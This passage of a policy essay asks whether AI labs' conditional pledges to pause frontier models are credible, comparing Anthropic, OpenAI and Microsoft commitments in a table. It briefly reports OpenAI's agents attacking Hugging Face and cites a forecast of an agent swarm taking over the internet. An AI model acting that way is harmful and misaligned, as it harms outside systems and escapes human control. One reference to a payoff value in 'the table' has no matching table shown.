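Microsoft had already accepted a different kind of check. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that in May the company agreed, along with Google and xAI, to give the government early versions of its models to test before release. Such tests could reveal a reason to hold a model back, but the agreement as GigaLaw described it did not set out when the government would block one.

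The government had also shown that it could hold models back. Nolan reported that, in the two months before the July statement, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The administration did this with few rules and little transparency, which is not a good system, but it is evidence against the claim that only a company's own restraint can slow a frontier model in the United States.

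### Slowing down alone

In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed laws with more definite conditions, which would let government agencies block a company from training or deploying a model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, adds that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. The wait would be much easier to check than most safety promises, because an evaluator inside the company could look at records of when staff began using a model for research.

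Anthropic adopted a version of this rule for itself, but with a 14-day wait. If a hypothetical company finished four such models a year, a 14-day rule would keep its researchers from using the newest one for 56 days of the year, a 60-day rule for 240 days, and a 90-day rule for nearly all year. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment that might grow. The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is right, Anthropic's rule reflects how much it thinks it can slow down alone.

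Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Smaller experiments continued, and he expected them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

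The company gives something up by doing this, and no rival had to act first, so this is a small counterexample to the claim that no company can slow down alone. But Anthropic itself decides whether its progress is satisfactory, and it has not published a standard that would let others predict the decision.

OpenAI has also stopped work on its own. It paused training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Nolan reported that OpenAI's safety policy also includes a pledge to pause development if risk reaches a "critical" level, until the company has better controls. Several outside experts thought the attack might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had by the time of Nolan's report. This shows the weakness of a condition that only the company can declare met. In September Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares until the company could "make confident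 safety decisions". By early December he was also backing limits on AI's capabilities, according to a headline in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Any such limit would require a way to measure capability and someone other than OpenAI to judge whether the limit had been reached.

### A pause that includes China

On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that both should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", especially of keeping it in place for long, and added that "we should try".

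A week earlier, Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. A pause that included China would address the first reason but not the other two, so he either changed his mind in a week or had been thinking in November only of pauses that China would not join. On the second reading, his position is consistent, and he is describing an assurance game.

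He expects a mix of separate measures instead. Democracies would limit how fast their own companies develop AI. Export controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation would slow China enough to make that feasible, and China would slow itself a little because AI threatens the Communist Party politically. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) gives the same outline. The US and Chinese governments might also negotiate some limits, such as hotlines for incidents and bans on the most horrific military uses.

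The table sets the commitments side by side, with Microsoft's for comparison.

| Commitment | Condition for stopping that outsiders could observe | Who checks | Binds without rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, 2023 to 2025 | Partly: capability levels, which proved ambiguous | Mainly Anthropic | Yes, until Anthropic rewrote it |
| RSP version 3, February 2026 | Partly: a capability threshold, plus evidence about rivals | Anthropic's executives, board and trust, and sometimes outside reviewers | Only with a clear lead |
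| Anthropic's June paper | Rivals in several countries stop too | Nobody named | No |
| Pacing the Frontier, July | None | Tools that do not yet exist | No |
| Amodei's three steps, September | None | Embedded evaluators | Only the promise to host evaluators |
| White House accord, September | None reported | Outside evaluators and company boards | No legal force |
| Amodei's proposed laws, November | Capability without matching safety, and a 60 to 90 day wait | Government agencies and outside testers | Would bind every company the law covered |
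| Anthropic's own steps, November | A 14-day wait, and unsatisfactory progress by January | Anthropic, with METR inside | Yes, but Anthropic can change them |
| OpenAI's "critical" level | Partly: a risk level in its policy | OpenAI | In part: reviewers say it has weakened its pledge |
| Amodei's post, December | A verified global pause that includes China | Nobody yet | No |
| Microsoft's framework | Partly: a risk it cannot reduce | Microsoft | Yes |

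Only the proposed laws combine an observable condition with an outside judge, and they are not in force.

### Stopping whatever others do

Suleyman's statement that companies should stop entirely if they can't align AI has no exception for China or for careless rivals. It sounds much firmer than Amodei's, but Amodei has also promised to stop if he comes to believe the task is hopeless.

Microsoft's framework would require a pause regardless of what competitors do, while Anthropic's policy lets the company take competitors into account. But of the two, only Anthropic has so far delayed a frontier model.

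A company should stop regardless of what its rivals do if continuing alongside them is worth less to it than stopping alone, so that the 1 in the table falls below 0. This could happen if nobody knew how to align AI, because the careful company's system would then be another source of the same danger. If careful work does make a system much safer, the 1 stays above 0, and it is reasonable to wait for others. The two executives may therefore be making different assumptions about how much safer careful work makes AI, but neither has said what evidence would show which assumption is right.

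### Whether a conditional promise is worth anything

Defenders of the conditional position reply that a company that pauses alone gives the lead to the least careful developer. This is exaggerated for a pause of a few weeks, since OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in August and was still at the frontier in December. In a longer pause, the lead would probably pass to OpenAI or Google, neither of which is the least careful developer. In Gan's model, one company's restraint even slows its rivals. But Gan assumed that all the companies were equally careful, and if the most careful one fell behind, the result could be worse than the model predicts. The reply is strongest against a pause of a year or more by one company, which few critics expect Anthropic to attempt without a sign that others would follow.

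Critics think a promise to stop isn't a real commitment if nobody expects its condition to be met. A smoker who promises to quit once everyone else in the city does can keep smoking without breaking the promise. Amodei puts the chances of his condition being met at "very low", and the company he runs profits as long as it isn't met.

Governments make promises of this kind, with mixed results. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Several have not, so it has never come into force. Yet the five oldest nuclear powers had all stopped test explosions by the end of 1996, rather than continuing until the treaty took effect.

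A conditional promise also suits an assurance game, where each player needs to know that the others would join. To be useful, the promise has to be specific enough for a rival to act on. Anthropic could name the companies that would have to stop, the inspectors whose word it would accept, and the number of days within which it would follow. It could also stop first for a month and offer to extend the pause for as long as inspectors confirmed that OpenAI and Google had stopped too. Its rivals would learn that the offer was real, and if they ignored it, Anthropic would have lost a month. It might need the government's approval to make such an offer without antitrust trouble.

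China's participation matters less for a short pause than for a long one. If American models are about seven months ahead, the American companies could stop together for three months and still be ahead when they resumed. Amodei opposes a pause by the American industry alone, as well as one by Anthropic. His best reason is that a three-month pause now would use up part of the lead, leaving less for pacing later, when models are more dangerous and the time might be more useful. But his own forecast of an agent swarm that could take over the internet implies that the dangerous period may begin as early as March 2027.
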